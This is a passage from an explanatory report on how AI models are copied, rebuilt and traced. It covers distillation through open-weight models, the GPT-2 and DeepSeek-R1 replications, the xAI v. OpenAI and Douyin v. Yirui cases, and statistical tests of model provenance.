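Anthropic has no contract with an American company that builds on the Chinese company's open-weight model. A copyright claim would be even weaker than one against the Chinese company, because any protected wording from Claude's answers would have to survive two rounds of training. Computer-access law doesn't apply, since the American company never used Anthropic's computers. Anthropic could bring a trade secret claim against a company that knew someone else had obtained a secret improperly, and after the September advisory a company could hardly claim not to have heard the allegations. But Anthropic would need to show that the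 downloaded model had passed on a particular secret, and that the information was still secret after anyone could download the model. The American company does have to follow the open-weight model's own licence, which may well allow what it is doing.

American companies already train on Chinese models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Thinking Machines, an American developer, used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 early in fine-tuning its Inkling model. If Kimi K2.5 was one of the models that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers, some of what Claude had learned may have reached Inkling lawfully. Sequoia's essay notes how odd it is that an American company can learn from a Chinese open model while American developers prohibit it from learning directly from their own models.

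The second-hand route can have a technical advantage, because a company that downloads the weights can see all of the model's probabilities. It can then use the first loss formula and learn more from each answer. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, suggests that open models may be easier to distil because developers can modify them. He argues that as those models improve, developers have less need to query Claude or GPT, and outsiders find it harder to tell which model was the teacher.

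## Retraining from know-how: the GPT-2 replications and xAI v. OpenAI

A company that distils a model needs the model's answers, and it usually has to accept the developer's terms to get them. A company that trains a model from scratch doesn't need those answers, so it doesn't have to accept the terms. It needs data, computing power and know-how. Researchers publish much of this know-how. Companies keep the rest confidential, but their engineers sometimes go to work for a rival.

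### Two students rebuild GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI withheld the full version because it worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a description of the method and a much smaller version, then released larger versions in stages.

That August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, put their own model of the same size online. OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

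The students' main problem was getting the training data. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on web pages linked from well-rated Reddit posts. It didn't release the text, but its paper explained how it had chosen the pages, so the students could collect similar ones. They shared their collection as OpenWebText. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that the dataset drew new interest four years later, when chatbots took off. For the training program, the students adapted code that the makers of another model, Grover, had published. The final training run used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The students' model had different weights from OpenAI's and learned from somewhat different text, but it predicted the words of most standard test documents about as well.

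Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, pointed out that OpenAI's strategy of delaying release relied on models like GPT-2 being difficult to replicate. OpenAI had no obvious legal claim against them, because they had promised it nothing, copied none of the withheld weights, and used a method that OpenAI had published. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the episode as a security problem because someone with harmful aims and similar resources could have done the same before defenders were ready.

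In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would release his full-size replication of GPT-2 on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. After talking to OpenAI and others, he decided to withhold it, although nothing obliged him to. His tests also showed that it was much weaker than OpenAI's model, so following a published method doesn't guarantee an equally capable model, even at the same size.

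### What the same result costs now

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, has estimated that GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000 to train, based on OpenAI using 32 of Google's TPU chips for 168 hours at about $8 per chip per hour. In January 2026 his program nanochat beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests after 3.04 hours of training, for about $73. In the post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy calculated that the cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of 2.5 every year.

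By March he had cut the training time to about two hours, mostly by switching to a better dataset, according to Blockchain.News' *Karpathy’s Nanochat Hits 2-Hour GPT-2 Training on 8x H100* (2026). At the same hourly price, a run would cost about $48.

If the cost of a $100 million training run fell at the same rate, a rival could match the result for about $1 million five years later. This is only a rough guide, because Karpathy measured one small model and had seven years of public research to draw on. A developer that publishes less gives its rivals less help, but they can still benefit from better chips and other developers' published research.

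### The reasoning models after DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, on January 20, 2025. It published the weights under the permissive MIT licence, along with a paper on the method, but withheld the training data and code. Since the licence allowed distillation, nobody had to rebuild R1 to escape a restriction. The attempts to rebuild it still give a good idea of how much a competent rival can learn from a paper.

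DeepSeek's method uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and the program gives each attempt a mark *r*, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, according to how far each is from the group's average:

*A* = (*r* − average mark) ÷ standard deviation of the marks

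Suppose the model gets two of eight attempts right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Details like this can matter a great deal. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt by a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University to reproduce DeepSeek's results. DeepSeek had applied its method to one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models and reported a score of 47 percent on a 2024 American mathematics competition. The team used the same Qwen model and the published algorithm but reached only 30 percent. They then made several changes, including skipping problems that the model always or never solved, and reached 50 percent with about half as many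 training steps as DeepSeek had used. They published their code and data.

Two groups at the University of California, Berkeley, worked on a smaller scale. TinyZero tested whether a small model would learn to check its own work while playing a number game. DeepScaleR gave further training in mathematics to a small model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

| Project | Date | Reported cost | How close it came |
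|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | January 2025 | Under $30 | Similar self-checking behaviour, but only on narrow tasks |
| DeepScaleR | February 2025 | About $4,500 | 43 percent on the 2024 competition, against 40 percent for OpenAI's o1-preview |
| DAPO | March 2025 | Not given | 50 percent on the same competition, against DeepSeek's 47 percent |

None of these projects rebuilt R1 from scratch. DeepSeek had built R1 on a much larger general model of its own, whereas the other teams started from other developers' weights. DAPO used know-how for the last stage of training and Alibaba's weights for everything before it, so Alibaba's licence still applied to the result. That licence was permissive, but if it had banned military use, the ban would still have applied even though the team devised its own method for the last stage.

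Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in November 2024 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, most of them open-weight, had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The estimates differ partly because American companies also release open-weight models. The estimates measure how soon a rival model appears, regardless of how it was built, and some of the developers may have saved time by distilling.

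### Why trade secret law allows rebuilding

A developer that wants a longer lead can stop publishing its methods and treat them as trade secrets. Most American companies that sue over stolen secrets use the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, often together with a similar state law. The federal act's definition of "improper means" excludes "reverse engineering, independent derivation, or any other lawful means of acquisition". A company that works out a rival's method through its own experiments may therefore use it, even if the rival developed it first and guarded it carefully.

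According to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, it is an open question whether that exclusion protects a customer who studies a hosted model in breach of its terms. The question doesn't arise for a company that retrains from published papers.

The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974) why the law gives secrets this limited protection. A division of Kewanee had spent more than $1 million and many years learning to grow large synthetic crystals for detecting radiation. By 1966 it could make one 17 inches across. Some of its employees, who had signed confidentiality agreements, left for a new company, Bicron. Bicron grew a 17-inch crystal within about nine months of its founding.

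Bicron argued that federal patent law displaced Ohio's trade secret law. An inventor who gets a patent must publish the invention and loses the exclusive right after a fixed period. Bicron argued that fewer inventors would seek patents if a state protected the same invention for as long as its owner kept it secret.

The Court disagreed because a trade secret is a much weaker right than a patent. It gives its owner no claim against independent inventors, and a leak can destroy it. Chief Justice Burger called patent law a barrier, whereas "trade secret law functions relatively as a sieve". He thought that few people with a clearly patentable invention would choose secrecy, and that if one person did keep a discovery secret, somebody else would probably make it before long and might publish it. Justice Douglas, dissenting, would have allowed Kewanee damages for the broken promises but not an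 injunction against using an unpatented process.

On this reasoning, Kewanee could sue Bicron because of how Bicron's people had learned the process, but it would have had no claim against a stranger who did similar research independently and grew the same crystal.

### What the xAI engineers were said to have taken

The Brown students had rebuilt a model that OpenAI withheld. In 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, accused OpenAI of getting xAI's know-how by hiring its staff. Eight xAI engineers and executives had left for OpenAI or accepted jobs there at around the same time that summer.

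On August 28 xAI sued one of them, the engineer Xuechen Li. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*, Li had signed a certificate on August 1 saying he had returned or deleted all of xAI's confidential material. xAI alleged he knew this was false. On September 2 Judge Rita Lin ordered him to hand over his personal devices and temporarily barred him from working on generative AI for a competitor, Courthouse News reported.

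xAI sued OpenAI itself on September 24. It alleged that OpenAI was targeting people who knew xAI's source code and its methods of launching data centres quickly, and inducing them to break their promises of confidentiality, according to Claims Journal (2025). The complaint concentrated on three people, and OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) summarises what it alleged about each:

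- **Xuechen Li** allegedly uploaded xAI's source code to his personal cloud account the day after an OpenAI recruiter sent him a link to what xAI believed was a storage site. xAI also believed that he had disclosed secrets in an interview presentation on July 13.
- **Jimmy Fraiture**, another engineer, allegedly copied source code and other files from his work laptop to a personal device after accepting OpenAI's offer. By xAI's own account he had deleted the code before he started at OpenAI on September 2.
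- **A senior finance executive** allegedly took knowledge of how xAI deploys data centres, which xAI called its "secret sauce". xAI did not allege that he had taken any files.

OpenAI (2025) denied wrongdoing in its answer to the complaint. It said that the link led to a folder of documents about pay and benefits, that Li could not upload anything to the folder, and that he had never sent OpenAI any code. It also said that all new employees must agree not to bring or use a former employer's confidential information. It noted that xAI's founders had themselves come from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

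### Why the court dismissed the case twice

xAI revised its complaint, and Lin dismissed the revised version on February 24, 2026. At that stage of an American lawsuit, the judge assumes that the specific facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they make the claim plausible. The judge need not accept bare conclusions. Lin therefore didn't decide whether the engineers had taken anything. She found that the complaint "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her.

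In *XAI V. OpenAI*, the lawyer Tishler (2026) explains the main gaps in xAI's allegations. xAI alleged that several people left at about the same time, exchanged encrypted messages with the same recruiter, and downloaded files while negotiating their new jobs. But it did not allege that OpenAI received the files, put them into its systems, or made a job conditional on them. The alleged facts were consistent with theft by employees and ordinary recruiting by OpenAI.

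An employer can also be liable for what its employees do at work, even if it did not encourage them. xAI could not use that rule for Li because he had never worked at OpenAI, which had withdrawn its job offer after the court order. As Tishler observes, xAI's early success in keeping Li away from OpenAI weakened its later case against the company.

In its motion, OpenAI had contrasted xAI's allegations with those in *Flexport v. Freightmate AI* (2025), a case from the same court. Flexport alleged that a former employee still had its secrets, and that his new company had used them to release a product with similar functions unusually fast. Those allegations were enough to let the claim continue, but xAI had no comparable product to point to.

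Lin allowed xAI to revise its complaint but refused to pause the case for six months while the company looked for more evidence. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026), she thought xAI should have investigated properly before suing. In March xAI filed a revised complaint, which added an allegation that OpenAI had encouraged Li to talk about his work at xAI while recruiting him.

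On June 15 Lin dismissed the case again, this time without permission to amend. She regarded questions about past projects as a routine part of hiring, and wrote that a contrary ruling could expose employers to liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026). She also found that xAI had failed to show that Li disclosed any of its secrets in his presentation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Stanciuc's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (2026) reports that the complaint at most described OpenAI passively receiving information, which doesn't violate the federal act.

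xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). On the day of that report, July 13, OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs. Apple had brought a trade secrets suit of its own against OpenAI a few days earlier.

The passive-receipt point protects a company that hears a secret in an interview without seeking it, but it would not protect one that recognised the secret, knew the candidate had no right to reveal it, and then used it.

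### Proving that a rival used a secret

If the Ninth Circuit revives the case, xAI will have to prove that OpenAI acquired or used a secret. A stolen training method may leave no visible trace in the finished model, whereas a company whose customer list is stolen can hear about the calls to its customers. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* surveys the indirect evidence that courts have accepted, including, in one case, odd bugs that a rival's software shared with the plaintiff's.

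Fast development can also be evidence of copying. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a self-driving car company accused two former executives of taking its source code to a start-up called AllRide. Ten weeks after one of them left, AllRide demonstrated advanced driving abilities that WeRide's expert thought nobody could have developed independently that quickly. AllRide had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide, where WeRide's code would need it. The court granted a preliminary injunction.

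This argument depends on how long honest development takes, and the public replications help defendants here. If a team can match a leading laboratory's result two months after reading its paper, a new model that appears two months after an engineer changes jobs isn't very suspicious. The argument is stronger for an unpublished method that others have tried and failed to find.

### What an engineer may remember

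Li and Fraiture allegedly copied files, but an engineer can also leave with only what they remember. The federal act protects a secret "whether or how stored", and most American courts treat a memorised secret like a copied one. In *Al Minor & Associates v. Martin* (2008), an employee of a pension consultancy left without any documents, set up a competing firm, and won 15 of his old employer's clients using details he remembered. The Ohio Supreme Court held him liable. It reasoned that the law protects the information, so an employee who remembers it should be in no better position than one who copies it.

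However, employees may keep their general skill, knowledge and experience, even if they acquired it at their employer's expense. Otherwise an experienced engineer could work only for the company that had trained her. The *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition*, an influential summary of American law by legal scholars, suggests how to distinguish general skill from trade secrets. Information is more likely to be a secret if it is specific to one company and rivals have tried and failed to develop it. It is more likely to be general skill if people throughout the industry know it, or if it is so closely tied to an employee's overall experience that she couldn't do similar work without it.

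European law makes the same distinction. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive allows independent discovery and gives no ground for limiting employees' use of experience and skills honestly acquired in the normal course of their work.

Employers have sometimes tried to avoid the problem by arguing that a former employee can't do the new job without using what she knows. This theory, called *inevitable disclosure*, succeeded in *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). A PepsiCo manager who knew the company's plans for selling sports drinks and bottled teas accepted a job at Quaker, which owned Gatorade and Snapple. The Seventh Circuit upheld an order that kept him out of the new job for about five months, although he had taken no documents.

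California rejects the theory. Its courts refuse to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor, and in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002) a state appeals court reasoned that inevitable disclosure would create such an agreement after the fact. Tishler thinks xAI was in effect asking Lin to make a similar inference, that OpenAI must have benefited because the engineers had taken secrets and then sought similar work there. The Defend Trade Secrets Act also limits the theory nationwide. Under the act, a court needs evidence of threatened misappropriation, such as the copied files in Li's case, to restrict someone's new job, and can't do so merely because of what that person knows.

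### Contracts about memory

An employer can list everything an engineer might learn as confidential, but that doesn't make general skill a trade secret. Li's agreement with xAI covered ideas, processes and formulas as well as code, according to PPC Land. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeals court treated broad confidentiality terms as a disguised ban on competing and refused to enforce them, because they would have kept a former employee from working in his kind of securities trading at all.

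Companies that share confidential information sometimes agree to a *residuals clause*, which lets the recipient's staff use whatever they retain in unaided memory. Suppose two developers discuss a merger and their engineers compare training methods. If the talks fail, such a clause could let either developer use a method that its engineers happen to remember. Without the clause, using that method could break the confidentiality agreement and violate trade secret law. The clause would usually not cover notes or anything the engineers had memorised on purpose, and it often gives no licence under patents or copyrights.

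An engineer who leaves one of these companies for a third can't rely on the clause for her old employer's own secrets.

### Taking away the head start

A company that proves a rival stole its trade secret will usually want the court to stop the rival from using it. Since the rival could lawfully have discovered the same thing later, many courts limit the order's length to the time the theft saved.

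The Ninth Circuit explained the approach in *Winston Research v. 3M* (1965). A division of 3M had spent about four years developing an unusually precise tape recorder. Former employees joined a new company, Winston, which built a machine with similar precision in about 14 months. 3M wanted a permanent injunction and Winston wanted none. The court upheld a two-year injunction. It reasoned that a permanent order would keep the engineers from using their general skills long after competitors could have worked out the secret from 3M's machines, while no order would let Winston keep a lead it had gained unfairly.

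The same court upheld an eight-month injunction in *Lamb-Weston v. McCain Foods* (1991), a dispute over a blade for cutting curly fries. An AI developer might not get a much longer injunction, because public researchers in the field often catch up within months.

### One engineer and three memories

Suppose Ines, an engineer at a developer called Alder, takes a job with its rival Birch. Both companies are in California. She brings no files, but she remembers a learning-rate schedule, a data mixture, and the fact that a certain training method failed.

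The *learning rate* controls how much each training step changes the weights. Ines remembers that Alder raised it over the first 2,000 steps and then gradually lowered it to a tenth of its peak. Papers and textbooks describe schedules like this, so Birch may use it, even though Ines first saw it at Alder and her contract calls all training settings confidential. If Alder had spent months testing schedules and found an unusual one that cut its costs by a fifth, that schedule would probably be a trade secret, and Birch could not use it.

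The data mixture is the share of the training text that comes from each kind of source. After 300 trial runs, Alder chose 41 percent web pages, 27 percent code, 14 percent scientific papers and 18 percent everything else. These figures are specific, valuable and unpublished, so Birch can't use them even though Ines never wrote them down. She may tell Birch that mixtures matter and help it design its own trials, because any experienced engineer could do that. If colleagues who have never heard Alder's figures run the trials and settle on 40 percent web pages and 28 percent code, they have derived the mixture independently. But if Ines tells them to start near 27 percent code, she has given them part of the secret, and the trials become weak evidence that Birch derived the mixture itself.

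The failed method is the hardest of the three. Alder spent four months learning that it works on small models and breaks down on large ones. The official commentary to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, says that expensive research proving a process doesn't work can be a trade secret. On that view, Birch would be using Alder's secret if it skipped the method because Ines had told it the result. But a court could hardly order Birch to repeat a failed experiment, and Alder would struggle to prove why Birch had never tried the method. If Ines knows only that methods of this type tend to become unstable, that is closer to general experience, which she may use. Birch's safest course is to let other people decide, without consulting Ines, whether to test the method.

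Suppose Ines does reveal the mixture and Birch trains a model on it. Alder sues and proves that Birch knew where the figures came from. If Birch would have needed five months to find a similar mixture by itself and Ines reduced that to one, Alder has a good argument for a four-month injunction, as well as damages. A third developer that finds the mixture through its own trials can still use it during the injunction. The court would also have to decide whether the injunction covers the finished model or only further training with the figures, because Birch can delete the figures from its files but can't easily remove their effect from the weights.

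## Douyin v. Yirui: proving that a model was copied or built independently

On March 31, 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court held that Yirui had used Douyin's AI model to make a comic-style photo effect. Yirui said it had developed its model independently, but it had no records to prove this. An American court would have left more of the burden of proof with Douyin. In either country, both sides could now use statistical tests to compare the models directly.

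### Two comic filters, seven weeks apart

Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, launched an effect on June 15, 2020 that turns a user's face into a comic character in real time. According to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court*, Douyin had trained the model behind the effect on characters hand-drawn by artists, matched with data from real people. On August 4, Yiruike (Yirui) added a similar "girl comic" effect to its photo app B612. Douyin sued for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and sought more than 5 million yuan.

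*科技法治典型案例集*, a casebook on technology and law from a Beijing government and party office, describes how the trial court in the city's Chaoyang District compared the two effects. Technical experts found that the pictures were highly similar in style, small details and even flaws. They then compared the models and found that they had much the same structure, resolution, activation functions (simple formulas that a network applies to its intermediate results) and data in their convolutional layers, the parts that scan an image for patterns.

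Some of these similarities are much better evidence of copying than others. Two honest teams could easily choose the same network structure and activation functions, since engineers often take these from published papers. But if the teams train their models separately, they are very unlikely to end up with the same learned parameters in the convolutional layers. Shared flaws are also suspicious.

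Yirui replied that it had hired an outside developer to create its model independently. The court told Yirui it had to prove this, but it never produced adequate evidence of the development process, training data or parameter tuning. The court also found that Yirui could have had access to Douyin's effect.

The appeal judges considered the access, the similarities and the missing evidence together and found it "highly probable" that Yirui had directly used the structure and parameters of Douyin's model, according to China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*. They upheld the trial court's award of 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs, about $220,000 in total. The trial court had rejected Douyin's other requests, including an order to stop.

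### Why unfair competition and not copyright

The judges relied on Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which requires businesses to compete honestly and follow business ethics. They reasoned that Douyin had invested heavily in the model, and that its trained parameters and structure had brought the company users and income. Yirui had avoided the cost of drawing the training data and training a model, and within weeks was competing for the same users.

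The court protected the model under this law but not under copyright law. Under Article 2, the judges could protect Douyin's investment without having to find a human author's expression in the parameters. That requirement is the main obstacle to copyright in weights in the United States. Article 2 also allowed Douyin to sue a company that had never accepted a licence.

Douyin had to show unfair conduct as well as investment, so the ruling differs from the "sweat of the brow" doctrine that the U.S. Supreme Court rejected in *Feist*, though the two may look similar. Under the court's reasoning, Yirui could still have offered a comic effect if it had commissioned its own drawings and trained its own model. The Beijing casebook warns against stretching the law to cover every new technology and says courts should allow "reasonable similarity" that comes from public research, lawful improvements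 or real differences in function.

### Who has to prove what in an American court

American courts differ on what a copyright defendant must do once access and similarity have raised a presumption of copying. The Ninth Circuit expects the defendant to show that the similarity probably has another cause. In *Keeler Brass v. Continental Brass* (1988), however, the Fourth Circuit required only some evidence of independent creation and left the plaintiff to persuade the court that copying had occurred.

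Trade secret plaintiffs have to prove that the defendant got or used the secret improperly. In *Sargent Fletcher v. Able* (2003), a California appeals court held that this burden stays with the plaintiff even if the defendant claims to have derived the information independently. The defendant may need to offer some evidence of its own work, but doesn't have to persuade the jury that its account is true.

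A plaintiff can meet this burden without direct evidence of theft. In *Pioneer Hi-Bred v. Holden Foundation Seeds* (1994), Holden said it had bred its corn from its own stock, but laboratory tests and field trials indicated that the corn came from Pioneer's secret breeding lines. The Eighth Circuit upheld an award of about $46.7 million.

Odd details can have the same effect. China's Supreme People's Court ruled against two makers of centrifugal compressors whose product codes followed a competitor's naming system and whose performance figures the competitor could reproduce from its own secret data. The two makers had admitted an earlier theft and could not explain the matching names. The court awarded the competitor 166 million yuan.

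An American defendant with no records might win a case like Yirui's but would be taking a large risk. Jurors may not believe a developer who claims to have spent months training a model but has no files from the work. The plaintiff can demand training files before trial, and a judge can penalise a company that destroyed them once it expected a lawsuit.

### Records worth keeping

Different records answer different accusations, so a developer needs more than one kind.

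| Record | What it helps to show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and checkpoints | The model grew from the developer's own random numbers | Whether the developer distilled another model |
| Training logs | When each run happened, with what settings, and how the model improved | Where the settings came from |
| Data sources, with dates | Who wrote or collected the training examples | Whether the developer started from copied weights |
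| Staff and access records | Who had worked on the rival's model or could open its files | Whether someone passed on a secret informally |

*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that trained models keep a detectable trace of their random starting weights. The researchers could match a model to its starting weights at every point in training that they tested. Models with different starting weights did not match, even after training on the same data in the same order. A developer that saved its starting weights could therefore ask an expert to confirm that the finished model came from those weights.

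The expert could also repeat the training between two checkpoints and see whether the result nearly matches the later one. That would make it harder for a company to invent a training history after someone sues.

Data records are especially important to a developer accused of distillation, because a distilled model can start from its own random weights. In another case in the Beijing casebook, a company had registered 1,505 hours of recorded Mandarin speech. The courts accepted the registration certificate as preliminary evidence that the company held the data and had collected it lawfully. Such a certificate doesn't prove that a particular model was trained on the data, so the developer would still need its logs.

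Staff records serve the same purpose as clean-room records. A company that hires an outside developer, as Yirui said it had, should require the contractor to keep all these records and hand them over.

Public records often contain too little detail to help show whether a model was copied or built independently. Ajibode and colleagues found that uploaders on Hugging Face often don't state how they made one model from another.

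### Comparing the weights

An expert who has both models' weights can test whether the models came from separate training runs. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that relies on the arbitrary order of a network's *hidden units*, the many small calculations within a layer. Swapping unit 17 with unit 902, along with all their connections, doesn't change the model's answers.

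Random starting weights put a model's units in no particular order, and standard training treats every position alike. There is therefore no reason to expect units at matching positions in two independently trained models to be especially similar. In a fine-tuned model and its parent they usually are, because fine-tuning leaves the units where they were.

The test first measures how similar the two models are, position by position. It then makes *T* copies of the first model, each with its units in a new random order, and compares every copy with the second model. Leaving aside ties, the result is a *p-value*:

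*p* = (1 + *k*) ÷ (*T* + 1)

Here *k* is the number of shuffled copies that resemble the second model more closely than the original does. If the models are independent, the original should resemble the second model no more closely than a typical shuffled copy does.

Zhu and colleagues used 99 shuffled copies to compare Meta's Llama 2 with two versions of the chatbot Vicuna. Vicuna 1.5 is a fine-tuned Llama 2, and none of the copies resembled it as closely as the original did, so *p* was (1 + 0) ÷ 100, or 0.01. Vicuna 1.1 came from the first Llama, which Meta had trained separately. Its *p* was 0.63, which the formula gives if 62 copies resembled it at least as closely as the original did.

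A p-value of 0.01 means that independently built models would produce a match at least this strong in about 1 of every 100 tests. It does not mean a 99 percent chance of copying. An investigator who tested 200 independently built models would expect about two such matches by chance.

The researchers also developed a faster test, which pairs the most similar units in the two models and checks whether they occupy the same positions. This test can produce far smaller p-values without thousands of shuffles. Of the 210 possible pairs among 21 models, 69 were related, and the test gave p-values close to zero for all 69. One of the related models, Llemma, started from a version of Llama 2 and then trained on another 750 billion tokens. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French developer Mistral, was related to Llama 2.

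To check for false alarms, the team trained two models with the same design and data but different starting weights and data order. They applied four tests at four stages of training. Only one of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, which could easily happen by chance.

A dishonest developer can defeat the simpler tests by shuffling a copied model's units. The researchers designed another test that first realigns the units, and it still worked after they retrained individual layers from scratch. It can also find shared parts in models of different sizes, but it doesn't produce exact p-values. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) presents another method, which computes p-values by comparing one pair of weight matrices at a time, without running the models.

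### Testing a model from its answers

Outsiders can't use these tests on a model kept on its developer's servers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that needs only the model's answers. They give the suspect model and its possible parent the same random prompts and count how often both produce the same next token. They also compare the suspect with *control models*, similar models that cannot be its parents.

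Suppose the suspect model agrees with its possible parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 480. That gap of 140 is far too large to be chance. If the closest control had agreed on 600 prompts, the gap of 20 could easily be chance. The test reports a match only if the suspect agrees with its possible parent more often than with every control by a statistically significant margin, using a stricter threshold to account for the number of comparisons.

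The researchers tried this test on more than 600 models. Of the models it flagged, 90 to 95 percent were derived from the parent it identified, and it detected 80 to 90 percent of all the derived models. That is good enough to start an investigation, but 5 to 10 percent of the accusations would be false. The largest models had about 4 billion weights, and nobody in the experiment was trying to avoid detection.

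Other methods look for a *fingerprint*, a measurable feature that tends to survive changes to a model. It may be a pattern in the weights or an unusual response to a special prompt. *AttnDiff* (2026) compared seven methods on 36 models derived from Llama 2 and 33 unrelated ones. Each method gave every model a score, and the chance that a derived model scored higher than an unrelated one ranged from 84 to 99 percent across methods.

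These figures can look better than the results a court would see. With a cutoff low enough to catch all 36 derived models, the *AttnDiff* method also flagged eight of the 33 unrelated models, giving it a precision of 82 percent. Raising the cutoff would protect more innocent developers but miss some copies.

The choice of controls matters too. *Model Correlation Detection via Random Selection Probing* (2025) describes a method that searches for prompts to which related models respond alike. Without an unrelated model in the search, the method sometimes found prompts that drew similar responses from models in general, which could lead to false accusations of copying.

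### Similar behaviour and distillation

Similar answers are weak evidence of copied weights. Zhu and colleagues compared how models distributed probability over the next token. CodeLlama, which Meta built from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than two independently trained models did from each other. A court that relied on this measure could mistake a derived model for an independent one, or the reverse.

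Nikolić and colleagues note that two medical models can produce very similar diagnoses because they do the same specialised job. Training on similar data can have the same effect. *Stemma* (2026), another method that works from a suspect model's answers, therefore treats models as unrelated if they share only a similar design, training or performance.

Distillation is harder to detect because the student has none of the teacher's weights. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent if it started from its own random weights, so passing their test would not clear a developer accused of distillation. A test that compares the models' answers might find a resemblance, but two models could also resemble each other because their developers bought training examples from the same supplier.

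A developer has a better chance of proving copying if it marks its model's answers in advance. It can use a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two lists and make the model slightly favour words from one of them. A student model trained on enough of those answers may learn the same preference. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a stronger version of this method, with a p-value that limits the rate of false alarms. In repeated trials on mathematics problems, the stronger version distinguished marked students from unmarked ones better than the two-list method did, while the teacher models remained about equally accurate. Marking can't help with answers that the developer has already given out unmarked.

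### Did Huawei's Pangu come from Qwen?

Huawei released the weights of its language model Pangu Pro MoE on June 30, 2025, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* by Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), suggested that Huawei had used *upcycling*, which turns an ordinary model into a "mixture of experts" that uses only some of its parts for each word.

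Yoon and colleagues examined four weight matrices in each layer's attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates words to one another. They calculated the standard deviation, a measure of spread, of the numbers in each matrix. They then plotted the results from the first layer to the last, which gave four curves for each model, and scored how closely the two models' curves matched. A score of 1 means the curves have exactly the same shape.

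Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The method also found close matches between some models and their known descendants, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from an earlier Qwen.

Huawei denied the accusation on July 5. According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, the company said it had trained Pangu from scratch on its own Ascend chips and had properly licensed and marked the open-source code it used. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub.

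The correlation was a good reason to investigate, but it did not prove that Huawei had copied Qwen. Each curve has only one number per layer, so the comparison uses a tiny fraction of the information in the weights. Yoon and colleagues accept that the curves reflect a model's design as well as its training history. They also found correlations as high as 0.9 within the Qwen family, not far below the score for Pangu.

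Their measure also can't produce a p-value through the shuffling test. Changing the order of a matrix's numbers doesn't change their standard deviation, so every shuffled copy would get the same score. This means a developer can't hide copying from the fingerprint by shuffling the units, but the score doesn't show how often independent models of similar design would match this well. Both models' weights are public, so researchers can compare individual units instead. Huawei could strengthen its case by releasing its starting weights, early checkpoints and training logs.

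Critics also pointed to a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for TMTPost. The notice suggests that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, consistent with Huawei's statement about open-source components. It doesn't show where the weights came from, because a developer can use another company's code to train a model from new random weights.

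Even a conclusive match would not show that Huawei had broken a usage restriction. Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache licence, which allows other companies to modify and distribute the model if they keep the required notices. If Huawei built on Qwen, the more serious problem would be its claim to have trained Pangu from scratch.

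## Government controls on weights, access and chips

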